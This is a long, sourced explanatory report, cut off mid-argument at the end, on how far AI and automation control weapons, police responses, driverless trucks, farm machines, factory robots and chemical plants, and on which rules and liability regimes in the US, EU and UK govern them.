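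Drones are becoming more independent because both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer them, and the signal is often weakest near the target. Some drones therefore carry a camera and a small computer that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and image-recognition software keeps the drone pointed at it. At 30 metres per second, the last 500 metres take about 17 seconds. If the signal is gone, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the vehicle or its crew surrenders.

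| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What it does without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator | Holds its course and altitude |
| Drone with final guidance | The operator marks it | Steers itself into the target |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990 | The commander sets an area, and engineers define the radar signals | Finds a radar and dives at it |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Rules about speed and direction | Fires at anything that fits |

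Drones with final guidance are well documented in Ukraine, but it is much less clear whether learned software has chosen a human target and killed someone without approval. United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data connection, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but didn't establish that the drones were operating that way or had killed anyone. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, mentions weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, with varying degrees of human oversight. No government appears to have confirmed such a killing. Outsiders would find it hard to prove one, because a video of the strike doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target.

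### Should a machine be allowed to kill?

Speed is the best argument for weapons that act on their own, at least in defence. If a missile is five seconds away, automatic fire is often the only defence. The argument is much weaker for attacks on people or buildings, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike.

Supporters also expect fewer mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and doesn't act out of fear or anger. The Vincennes case gives this some support, since a frightened crew misread correct data. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope AI could compare a planned target with public maps and flag anything odd, such as a school, for a person to review. But that is an argument for using AI to check people's decisions, which doesn't require letting it fire.

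The dignity argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, whoever kills should at least be able to recognise the victim as a human being and decide not to kill. Critics can object that a gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away never sees the victims. Heyns's supporters can answer that the gunner still decided to fire at that place and could have refused. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a person has to judge each target or only the attack as a whole.

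Accountability is a separate worry. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon's choices are unpredictable, it is unfair to blame either the commander or the programmer for them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) makes commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI. This settles who is responsible for an illegal strike, but a commander can't prevent an error that nobody could have foreseen.

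Two automatic systems could start a fight that neither side wanted. If each responded to the other within five seconds, they could exchange 24 rounds of fire in two minutes, perhaps before the two governments had spoken. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction, but he needed time to doubt it. Limiting automatic fire to incoming missiles, as ship defences mostly do, reduces the risk of an unwanted fight because shooting down a missile harms nobody.

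### The US directive and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last substantially updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked counts only as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that these definitions need an update as the Pentagon builds AI into weapons.

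The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. Campaigners want a stricter test, "meaningful human control". Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, but some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

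In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The Pentagon is also planning a command for autonomous warfare. In October it was still a concept, with a target date of October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported new deadlines for the work in December.

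The AI company Anthropic negotiated a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept limits from a contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

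In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic "illegal and baseless" and found that it had punished a critic, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel label under a different rule. The majority didn't dispute the California judge's conclusions but held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. It based its decision on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might add more. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

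Anthropic mainly argues that AI models are not reliable enough to use in weapons. The government argues that a supplier could, during an operation, disable a system that troops depend on. Both could be true, so a military that accepts the government's argument still has to test whether the model is reliable. Neither court ruling settles that question.

### What did the UN talks decide in 2026?

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its decisions need consensus, so one state can block any of them. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

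On 21 November 2026, the members agreed on a compromise under which government experts will spend two years drafting an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the compromise included no mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. Its proposal would probably allow a Phalanx that fires only at missiles, so the states that want a treaty and those that rely on automatic defences may disagree less than they appear to.

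### A school in Baltimore County, October 2025

Police software usually can't use force, but it can send armed people to someone. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The public accounts of the school district, the police and Omnilert, the company that supplied the software, give this sequence:

1. Omnilert's image-recognition software, which monitored the school's cameras, flagged the boy's crisp packet as a possible gun.
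2. An Omnilert employee looked at the image and passed it to the district's safety team.
3. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal, who didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and he called for support.
5. Officers arrived in several cars, pointed guns at the boy, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

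A person checking the alert caught the mistake, but police still handcuffed an unarmed boy at gunpoint. The alert had already reached someone who could act on it, and the cancellation did not reach them in time. Omnilert admitted that the detection was false but said its process had worked as intended. That may be true of the software and its reviewers, but the boy's safety depended on everyone who passed the message on. The district could have withheld the alert from the principal until the safety team had checked it, or sent the image with every call for police.

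Guns in schools are rare, so most alerts will be false even with good gun-detection software. If 100 schools had one visible gun a year between them, and the software gave each school one false alert a month, there would be 1,200 false alerts for every real gun. If reviewers rejected 99% of the false alerts, police would still respond to 12 of them a year.

The software can also miss a gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student. Omnilert's software was running there but didn't detect the gun, which officials attributed to the position of the cameras. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alerts but cause it to miss more guns.

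### Arrests after face recognition

Face recognition leads to arrests more slowly. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photos and returns the most similar faces. If the database holds 10 million people and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search produces about ten false matches, and no correct one if the culprit isn't in the database.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry security video. Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked Williams. Her choice added very little to the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. This was another common-cause failure, because the software had chosen Williams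 for his resemblance to the man in the video, so anyone comparing photos with that video was likely to choose him too.

In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone based only on face recognition or on a photo line-up that follows directly from it. The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States involving face recognition by January 2025. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always disclose that they used the software. Most of the people in the known cases are Black. In 2019, NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

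### Police drones and San Francisco's robots

Police drones are mostly flying cameras. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls, often before officers arrive. The drone may fly itself to the address, but a pilot controls it and watches the video. The department has described a call reporting a man with a gun. The drone's camera showed that he was holding a cigarette lighter, and the pilot could tell officers before they met him, which is what police in Baltimore County needed.

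American police have used a robot to kill at least once. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five officers and then hid in a building. Police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them beside him. An officer controlled the robot throughout.

In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use explosives against a barricaded attacker. Opponents feared that killing from a distance would become too easy and that police would use the robots mainly in poor and minority neighbourhoods. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later.

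All of the city's robots were remote-controlled, so the debate about "killer robots" concerned police power and the use of force from a distance, and hardly touched on AI. No American police department appears to use a robot that can decide on its own to use force.

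## How far does the problem extend to freight, farms and factories?

Driverless trucks, tractors and factory robots can kill people, but usually only those nearby. The risk becomes more like that of an electrical grid when one flaw affects a whole fleet, or when a mistake releases something that spreads, such as a toxic gas. To compare these machines with power, water and transport systems, it helps to ask how soon an error causes harm, how many people it can harm, whether stopping is safe, and whether many machines share the same flaw.

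### What does a driverless truck have to decide?

On a motorway, a self-driving truck's software has to identify whether a dark shape ahead is a strip of tyre or a plastic bag, and predict whether a merging car will slow down. Braking hard for a bag could cause a crash behind the truck, and swerving could overturn it. The truck's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the software reacts plus its braking distance.

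A loaded self-driving truck travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) needs about 120 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². If a wet road halves the braking, it needs about 225 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 29 metres more in either case.

Aurora, the American company with the most driverless trucking experience, combines cameras with radar and lidar. Its president says the truck can see ten football fields ahead, "37 seconds faster than your average human", according to CBS News' *When will driverless 18-wheelers hit North Texas highways?* At 65 mph, a truck covers ten football fields in 31 to 38 seconds, depending on whether the end zones count, so the 37 seconds is probably the total warning time, not the lead over a human driver. That is still far more time than the truck needs to stop, as long as no hill or bend blocks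 the view and the software recognises the hazard.

Driverless trucks already handle some ordinary road courtesies, but they can't sound their horns by themselves. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes one that let cars merge and another that changed lanes to give a truck on the shoulder more room.

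### Why stopping in a lane can kill

A truck stopped in its lane is an obstacle for everyone behind it. In May 2026 a truck with a human driver overturned across two lanes of a Florida motorway before dawn. A passing driver got out to help, and a Tesla hit him and the truck, killing him and two of the Tesla's passengers, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*. Tesla reported to the regulator that a driver-assistance system had been active within 30 seconds of the crash.

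Automation in other vehicles may make such crashes more likely. In September 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Comma.ai, which sells an add-on device for assisted driving. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that five cars with the device had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane, killing three people. One hit an empty police car with its emergency lights on. The investigation is at an early stage, and some of the cars may have been running software that third parties had modified.

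A driverless truck with a fault should usually keep going until it can leave the road. John Nohinek, a lawyer for people injured in truck crashes, told CBS News that some motorways around Dallas have no shoulders. If the next safe place is 2 miles away and the truck slows to 45 mph, it has to steer and brake reliably for almost three minutes after the fault. Volvo's driverless trucks have backup braking, steering and communications for this reason.

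Stopping on the shoulder is safer than stopping in a lane, but it still carries some risk. American rules require the driver to put out warning triangles, the farthest about 60 metres behind the truck on a divided highway. A truck without a driver can't do this, so in October 2026 the federal trucking regulator instead allowed flashing beacons on the cab, which work immediately. The independent truckers' association OOIDA and safety groups objected, and the Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption "regulatory malpractice", according to *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* in Land Line, OOIDA's magazine.

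In July 2026 NHTSA told developers that driverless vehicles had shown a "clear pattern" of driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and fire engines (RTTNews, *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response*, 2026). The complaints mainly concern robotaxis, but an articulated truck would be much harder for firefighters to move.

### How strong is the safety record?

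Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It passed 100,000 driverless miles that October, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). The total reached nearly 440,000 by the end of June 2026 and 500,000 by October. One route runs 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix and takes about 15 hours, as Jacobs explains in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. A lone human driver would have to stop for a 10-hour rest on the way.

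Aurora reported no "Aurora Driver-attributed" collisions through June 2026, a count that leaves out any collision it blames on someone else. Many of the earlier trips also carried an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker Paccar, though Aurora says the observer didn't drive or supervise. In July 2026 Aurora launched trucks with nobody in the front seats, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). The consultancy Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case and found it well structured, which supports the company's argument but doesn't replace evidence from the road.

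Nohinek compared Aurora's mileage with the 190 billion miles that American truck drivers cover each year. Measuring a crash rate takes fewer miles than that, but Aurora's half a million is far too few to measure the rate of fatal crashes. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles. By the rule of three, Aurora would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its trucks do better. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would take four and a half years to cover that distance. The software would change during that time, since it went through four major releases in Aurora's first year alone.

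Aurora's competitors have less driverless experience on these motorways. Kodiak was still running between Dallas and Houston with a safety observer in September 2026 and planned to remove the observer by year's end, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Volvo plans to start running trucks without drivers in early 2027.

A shared flaw could affect every truck in a fleet at once. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles after one of its empty taxis drove into floodwater in San Antonio at about 40 mph. If Aurora reached its target of 30,000 trucks by 2030, a similar recall would idle about 1% of America's roughly 3 million tractor-trailers, with little effect on shops. But if the same trucks all stopped where they were, they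 could block motorways in several states.

### Ships and port vehicles

Ports have used driverless vehicles since the 1990s, when a terminal in Rotterdam began moving containers on carts that followed markers in the ground. People stay out of the area while the carts run, so a cart can nearly always stop safely.

Ships are much harder to stop. A large one can travel several kilometres before stopping, and it keeps drifting if it loses power. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power near Baltimore and hit a bridge about four minutes later, killing six road workers. Its full crew couldn't restore control in time. A ship without a crew would need equipment that kept its steering working through such a fault. Commercial experience with crewless ships is still limited. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, whose owner planned for it to sail without people, entered service in 2022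 with a crew on board.

### Tractors and sprayers

An autonomous tractor typically follows a planned path by satellite navigation, while a neural network checks camera images for obstacles. If it detects one, the tractor stops and alerts the farmer by phone. At 10 km/h, with half a second to react and gentle braking, the tractor stops in about 3 metres. The main danger is that the software misses someone, such as a child in a tall crop or a worker behind a cloud of dust.

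Some sprayers use cameras to find weeds and open only the nozzles above them. Missing a weed is a minor loss. Continuing to spray after the wind has turned towards people in the next field is more serious, but the machine can stop simply by shutting its nozzles.

Farm work was already dangerous before autonomous machines. Nearly 600 farm workers died on the job in the United States in 2019, down from about 1,000 a year in the early 1990s, according to *REDECA*, a review of AI in workplace safety. The review attributes the fall mainly to a smaller workforce. Driverless tractors may reduce deaths further, since nobody is in the cab if one overturns.

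### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, a solar storm disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted satellite-navigation signals across the American Midwest during corn planting. Positions were wrong by up to 230 feet (70 metres), according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*. Rows of corn are usually about 76 centimetres apart. A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media, "All the tractors are sitting at the ends of the field" (*Solar storm knocks out tractor GPS systems during peak planting season*).

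The tractors were mostly following ordinary satellite guidance, with a person in the cab. Thousands of machines relied on the same signals, which made this a common-cause failure rather than a failure of learned AI. According to John Deere's own account, *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*, the company's older receivers were the most affected, while its newest series tracked about 40 satellites at once and could discard the distorted signals.

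Farmers couldn't always go back to steering by hand. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) quotes a Minnesota farmer whose planter had no manual switch. Navigation also shuts off individual sections of a planter so that it doesn't plant the same ground twice, a job people can't do by hand (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, 2025). Many farmers thought their own machine had broken. Forecasters had warned airlines and utilities about the storm but didn't know how it would affect farms.

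The harm came from planting late. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024) gives figures for Illinois, where corn planted on 10 May can reach about 95% of its maximum yield and corn planted on 31 May about 85%. On land that can yield 200 bushels an acre, the delay costs 20 bushels. A 12-row planter covers 20 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage leaves 80 acres unplanted. If they all have to wait until the end of May, with corn at $4.50 a bushel:

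loss = acres delayed × bushels lost per acre × price = 80 × 20 × $4.50 = $7,200

Griffin and colleagues estimate that the Midwest lost between $70 million and $1.7 billion worth of corn. The range is wide because they had to assume how many farms stopped and for how long. They put the average loss across all American corn land at one or two bushels an acre, though their highest estimate is almost five. A normal crop is around 180 bushels an acre, so even the highest estimate is less than 3% of the crop.

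An outage of hours or days is expensive for farmers but doesn't threaten the food supply. The danger would be greater if a faulty update disabled one manufacturer's tractors for weeks during planting or harvest. Food processing may be more vulnerable because it depends on fewer sites. In 2021 a cyberattack on the meat company JBS briefly closed plants that handle about a fifth of American beef.

Machine learning might help farms keep working in the next solar storm. According to farmdoc daily, developers are working on machines that steer by camera, which wouldn't need satellites. Dust and darkness could interfere with the cameras, but a tractor that could steer by either camera or satellite would be more likely to keep working.

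### Factory robots

Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement inside a fence, and a switch on the gate stops the robot when someone opens the gate. People are in most danger when they have to work inside the fence. In 1984, a die-casting worker with 15 years' experience died after getting trapped between a robot and a steel safety bar, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. He had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

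*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths in 26 years. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. Injuries are more common. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

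In November 2023 a robot killed a man at a South Korean plant that packed peppers. He worked for a robotics company and was checking a sensor when the robot's arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Police suspected that the robot had misidentified him as a box of vegetables. The reports don't establish whether its recognition software used machine learning, but a device that cut the power while he was within reach would have protected him either way.

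Collaborative robots work without a fence, so they have to slow down or stop near people, or limit the force of any contact. In simplified form, the first method requires:

minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, the minimum separation is about 0.9 metres. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time, while the arm travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. Engineers add a margin for sensor errors.

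Force limits depend on what the robot is holding. The German Aerospace Center ran collision tests, partly on lamb tissue, with a lightweight KUKA arm holding sharp tools. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, accordingly applies the word "collaborative" to the whole application instead of the arm. It also includes force limits that were previously in a separate document, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

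Mobile and humanoid robots that learn tasks from examples are harder to assess, because engineers can't list every movement in advance. Engineers can still put the speed and force limits in a separate controller that the learned software can't change. A humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power, so it needs time to sit or kneel before it shuts down. A bad update could reach hundreds of robots overnight, but each robot could injure only the people beside it.

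### Chemical plants

A chemical plant can harm people who have never been near it. In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction. Toxic gas spread through the city at night and killed thousands of people. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. In a light wind of 2 metres per second, gas travels a kilometre in just over eight minutes, which leaves little time to warn anyone.

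Reactions like this can run away because heat speeds them up. Many roughly double their rate with every 10°C. Suppose a reactor at 80°C produces 100 kilowatts of heat, and cooling water at 30°C removes all of it. At 90°C the reaction produces 200 kilowatts, but the cooling removes only 120, because it grows in proportion to the temperature difference. At 100°C the reaction produces 400 kilowatts and the cooling removes 140. A controller that lets the temperature drift too far therefore can't recover with normal cooling. Shutting everything down may increase the danger, since the reaction continues after the cooling pump stops. Making the reactor safe may require adding a chemical that ends the reaction, or venting the contents to a tank that can hold them.

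In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning agent had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Such a short trial provides little evidence of how the agent would handle an emergency, and the plant would still need separate protection for that. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a faulty instrument showed the liquid level in a tower falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm also failed. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers.

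### Which of these risks are like the grid's?

| Use | Time from error to harm | People exposed | Is stopping safe? | Can one flaw reach many machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck | Seconds | People in nearby vehicles | Usually, if clear of traffic | Yes |
| Ship without a crew | Minutes | People on other ships, bridges and docks | Often not near land | Yes, but few are in service |
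| Tractor or sprayer | Seconds for a bystander, months for a crop | People in or near the field | Usually | Yes |
| Factory robot | Less than a second | People within reach | Usually, but a humanoid may fall | Yes |
| Chemical plant | Minutes to hours | Workers, and sometimes a whole town | Often not | Less easily, because plants differ |

Chemical plants that hold large amounts of toxic or explosive material pose the risk most similar to the grid's. One error can endanger thousands of people, and switching off may not help. But a failure at one plant doesn't normally cause failures at others, as it can with substations.

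Factory robots and individual farm machines are mostly workplace hazards, and guards, training and automatic stops work well against them. Satellite navigation on farms resembles the grid in that a single disturbance can stop machines across several states. But the harm builds up over a season, and farmers can usually make up some of the lost time.

Driverless trucks are harder to classify. A crash involving one truck is a road accident, however serious, but a fleet large enough to block the main freight routes would be closer to critical infrastructure. Its owner would need to plan for all the trucks stopping at once.

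## Who decides what AI may control, and who answers for its errors?

In most countries, the company that runs the infrastructure decides what AI may control, as long as it meets safety rules that mostly don't mention AI. The company is usually also the first to answer for an error. Its contracts and liability law determine how much of the cost it can pass on to its suppliers.

Two kinds of rule limit the company's choice. General AI rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, cover certain uses of AI in any industry. Sector rules cover a grid, an aircraft or a water supply, whatever technology runs it. Both can leave gaps. A general rule may define what it covers so narrowly that it leaves out a dangerous controller. A sector rule may limit the chlorine in the water without covering the software that sets the dose, so the regulator may discover a faulty controller only after the water exceeds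 the limit.

### When is AI a "safety component" in Europe?

The AI Act places detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI. High-risk AI includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

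At the pumping station, a learned monitor that stops the pump when the pressure is too high would clearly qualify as a safety component. A learned controller that sets the pump's speed should qualify too, because its failure could burst the main. But the Act's explanatory introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as parts the system can function without, and the pump needs its controller. The definition should outweigh the introduction, though a vendor would have a reason to argue otherwise.

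Forecasts are harder to classify. The Act exempts some AI that only does preparatory work for human decisions, so a grid company could claim that exemption for its demand forecasts, even though a bad forecast can endanger the grid.

Three articles matter most for control:

- **Article 9** requires the maker to manage risks throughout the system's life. The maker has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds chosen in advance.
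- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, ignore its output and stop it safely.
- **Article 15** requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security. If the system keeps learning in use, the maker has to prevent its own biased outputs from distorting what it learns next.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties the form of human oversight to the system's risk, independence and setting, much as Sharma and Pursiainen match oversight to a task's complexity and the severity of a failure. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a fast controller with limits set in advance could comply.

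The makers of infrastructure AI may assess their own compliance with the Act, without an outside check. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until someone changes their design significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2030. A private water company that installed a dosing controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside these rules.

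Aviation and rail mostly stay under their own laws, which the EU has to adapt to the AI Act's requirements. A separate law for machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A factory robot's person detector could therefore need an independent check when a water plant's chlorine monitor doesn't, even though the monitor protects far more people.

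### Who pays under European law?

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Makers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates or by what the system learns after sale.

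The directive compensates people, not companies, and it doesn't cover property used only for business. A factory that loses a week's production in a blackout would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

### Which American rules bind anyone?

The United States has no general AI law for infrastructure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says the federal government relies on executive powers and on laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

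The most detailed federal advice on AI in systems that control machinery is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), written with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. The agencies first ask operators to consider whether established technology would do the job. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can present invented information as fact. NSA (2025), one of the partners, summarises the general test as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

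Much of the guidance concerns suppliers. Operators should negotiate contracts that make vendors disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. They should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance may get before the plant returns to conventional control. This advice is sensible, but it is voluntary, as CISA and its partners state in their disclaimer. The May 2026 guidance on agents is also voluntary.

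In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a broader framework that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. *Homeland Security Unveils Groundbreaking AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (Rinko, 2024) describes it as a set of recommendations. President Trump later revoked the 2023 order that had led to it (IBTimes UK, *Alisa Valdes-Rodriguez Warns Trump's AI Deregulation Could Weaken US Cybersecurity*). DHS doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn or updated the framework, so companies can still follow it voluntarily.

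| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Nobody | Advises limits on AI that controls equipment |
| 2024 DHS framework | Nobody | Suggests who should be responsible for what |
| NERC reliability standards | Companies on the high-voltage grid | Apply whatever software a company uses |
| FAA certification rules | Aircraft makers and airlines | Aircraft software needs approval before use |
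| Federal Railroad Administration rules | Railways on the national network | New train-control software needs a safety case |
| New York's 2026 order | Electric, gas and water utilities in the state | Utilities must report their AI but may keep using it |

Congress made NERC's standards mandatory in 2005, two years after the Ohio blackout, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards require certified people in control-room jobs that affect the grid in real time, which would probably stop a company from letting an AI run a control room alone. But they generally cover only equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, so state regulators oversee most local networks.

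The Federal Railroad Administration requires a railway to show that new computer-based signalling won't be riskier than the system it replaces. An obstacle detector that uses machine learning would have to meet a similar test if it became part of train control. The FAA approves aircraft software before it is used in flight. It also runs air traffic control, so it is both the customer for planning tools such as SMART and the main judge of their safety.

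Water systems have the weakest federal rules on control software. The Environmental Protection Agency limits what may be in the water, but it has no standards for control equipment like those NERC sets for the grid. In 2023 the agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew it months later after states and water associations sued.

### New York asks utilities what they use

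On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for managing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission will use their answers to decide what rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

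The order could produce a list of which AI systems can act without approval, which is missing from the public evidence on power and water. Much depends on what the utilities count as AI. The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The December 2025 guidance uses almost the same definition and counts ladder logic as AI. One utility might therefore list every automatic pump and another only its chatbot. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early, but didn't mention control.

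Connecticut may conduct a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned its utility regulator for one, which would cover how closely people oversee each AI system and which outside vendors are involved. The petition imposes no requirements unless the regulator acts on it.

### Britain relies on its existing regulators

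The United Kingdom has no general AI law either, so the regulators for energy, water, rail and aviation apply their existing powers. The industry body techUK, whose members include companies that sell AI, accepts this approach but finds it incomplete. Its *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (December 2026) asks the government to map where infrastructure companies use AI and who is responsible for it, which is close to what New York ordered. It also recommends that regulators publish shared expectations and add AI to existing incident-reporting systems.

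Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. A regulator would still have to decide whether keeping control means that people approve each action or set limits beforehand.

### Do learning systems leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that they can. In simplified form, his argument has four steps:

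1. We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody could. The maker answers if it doesn't work as described, and the operator answers for using it wrongly.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so in some cases neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted what it did.
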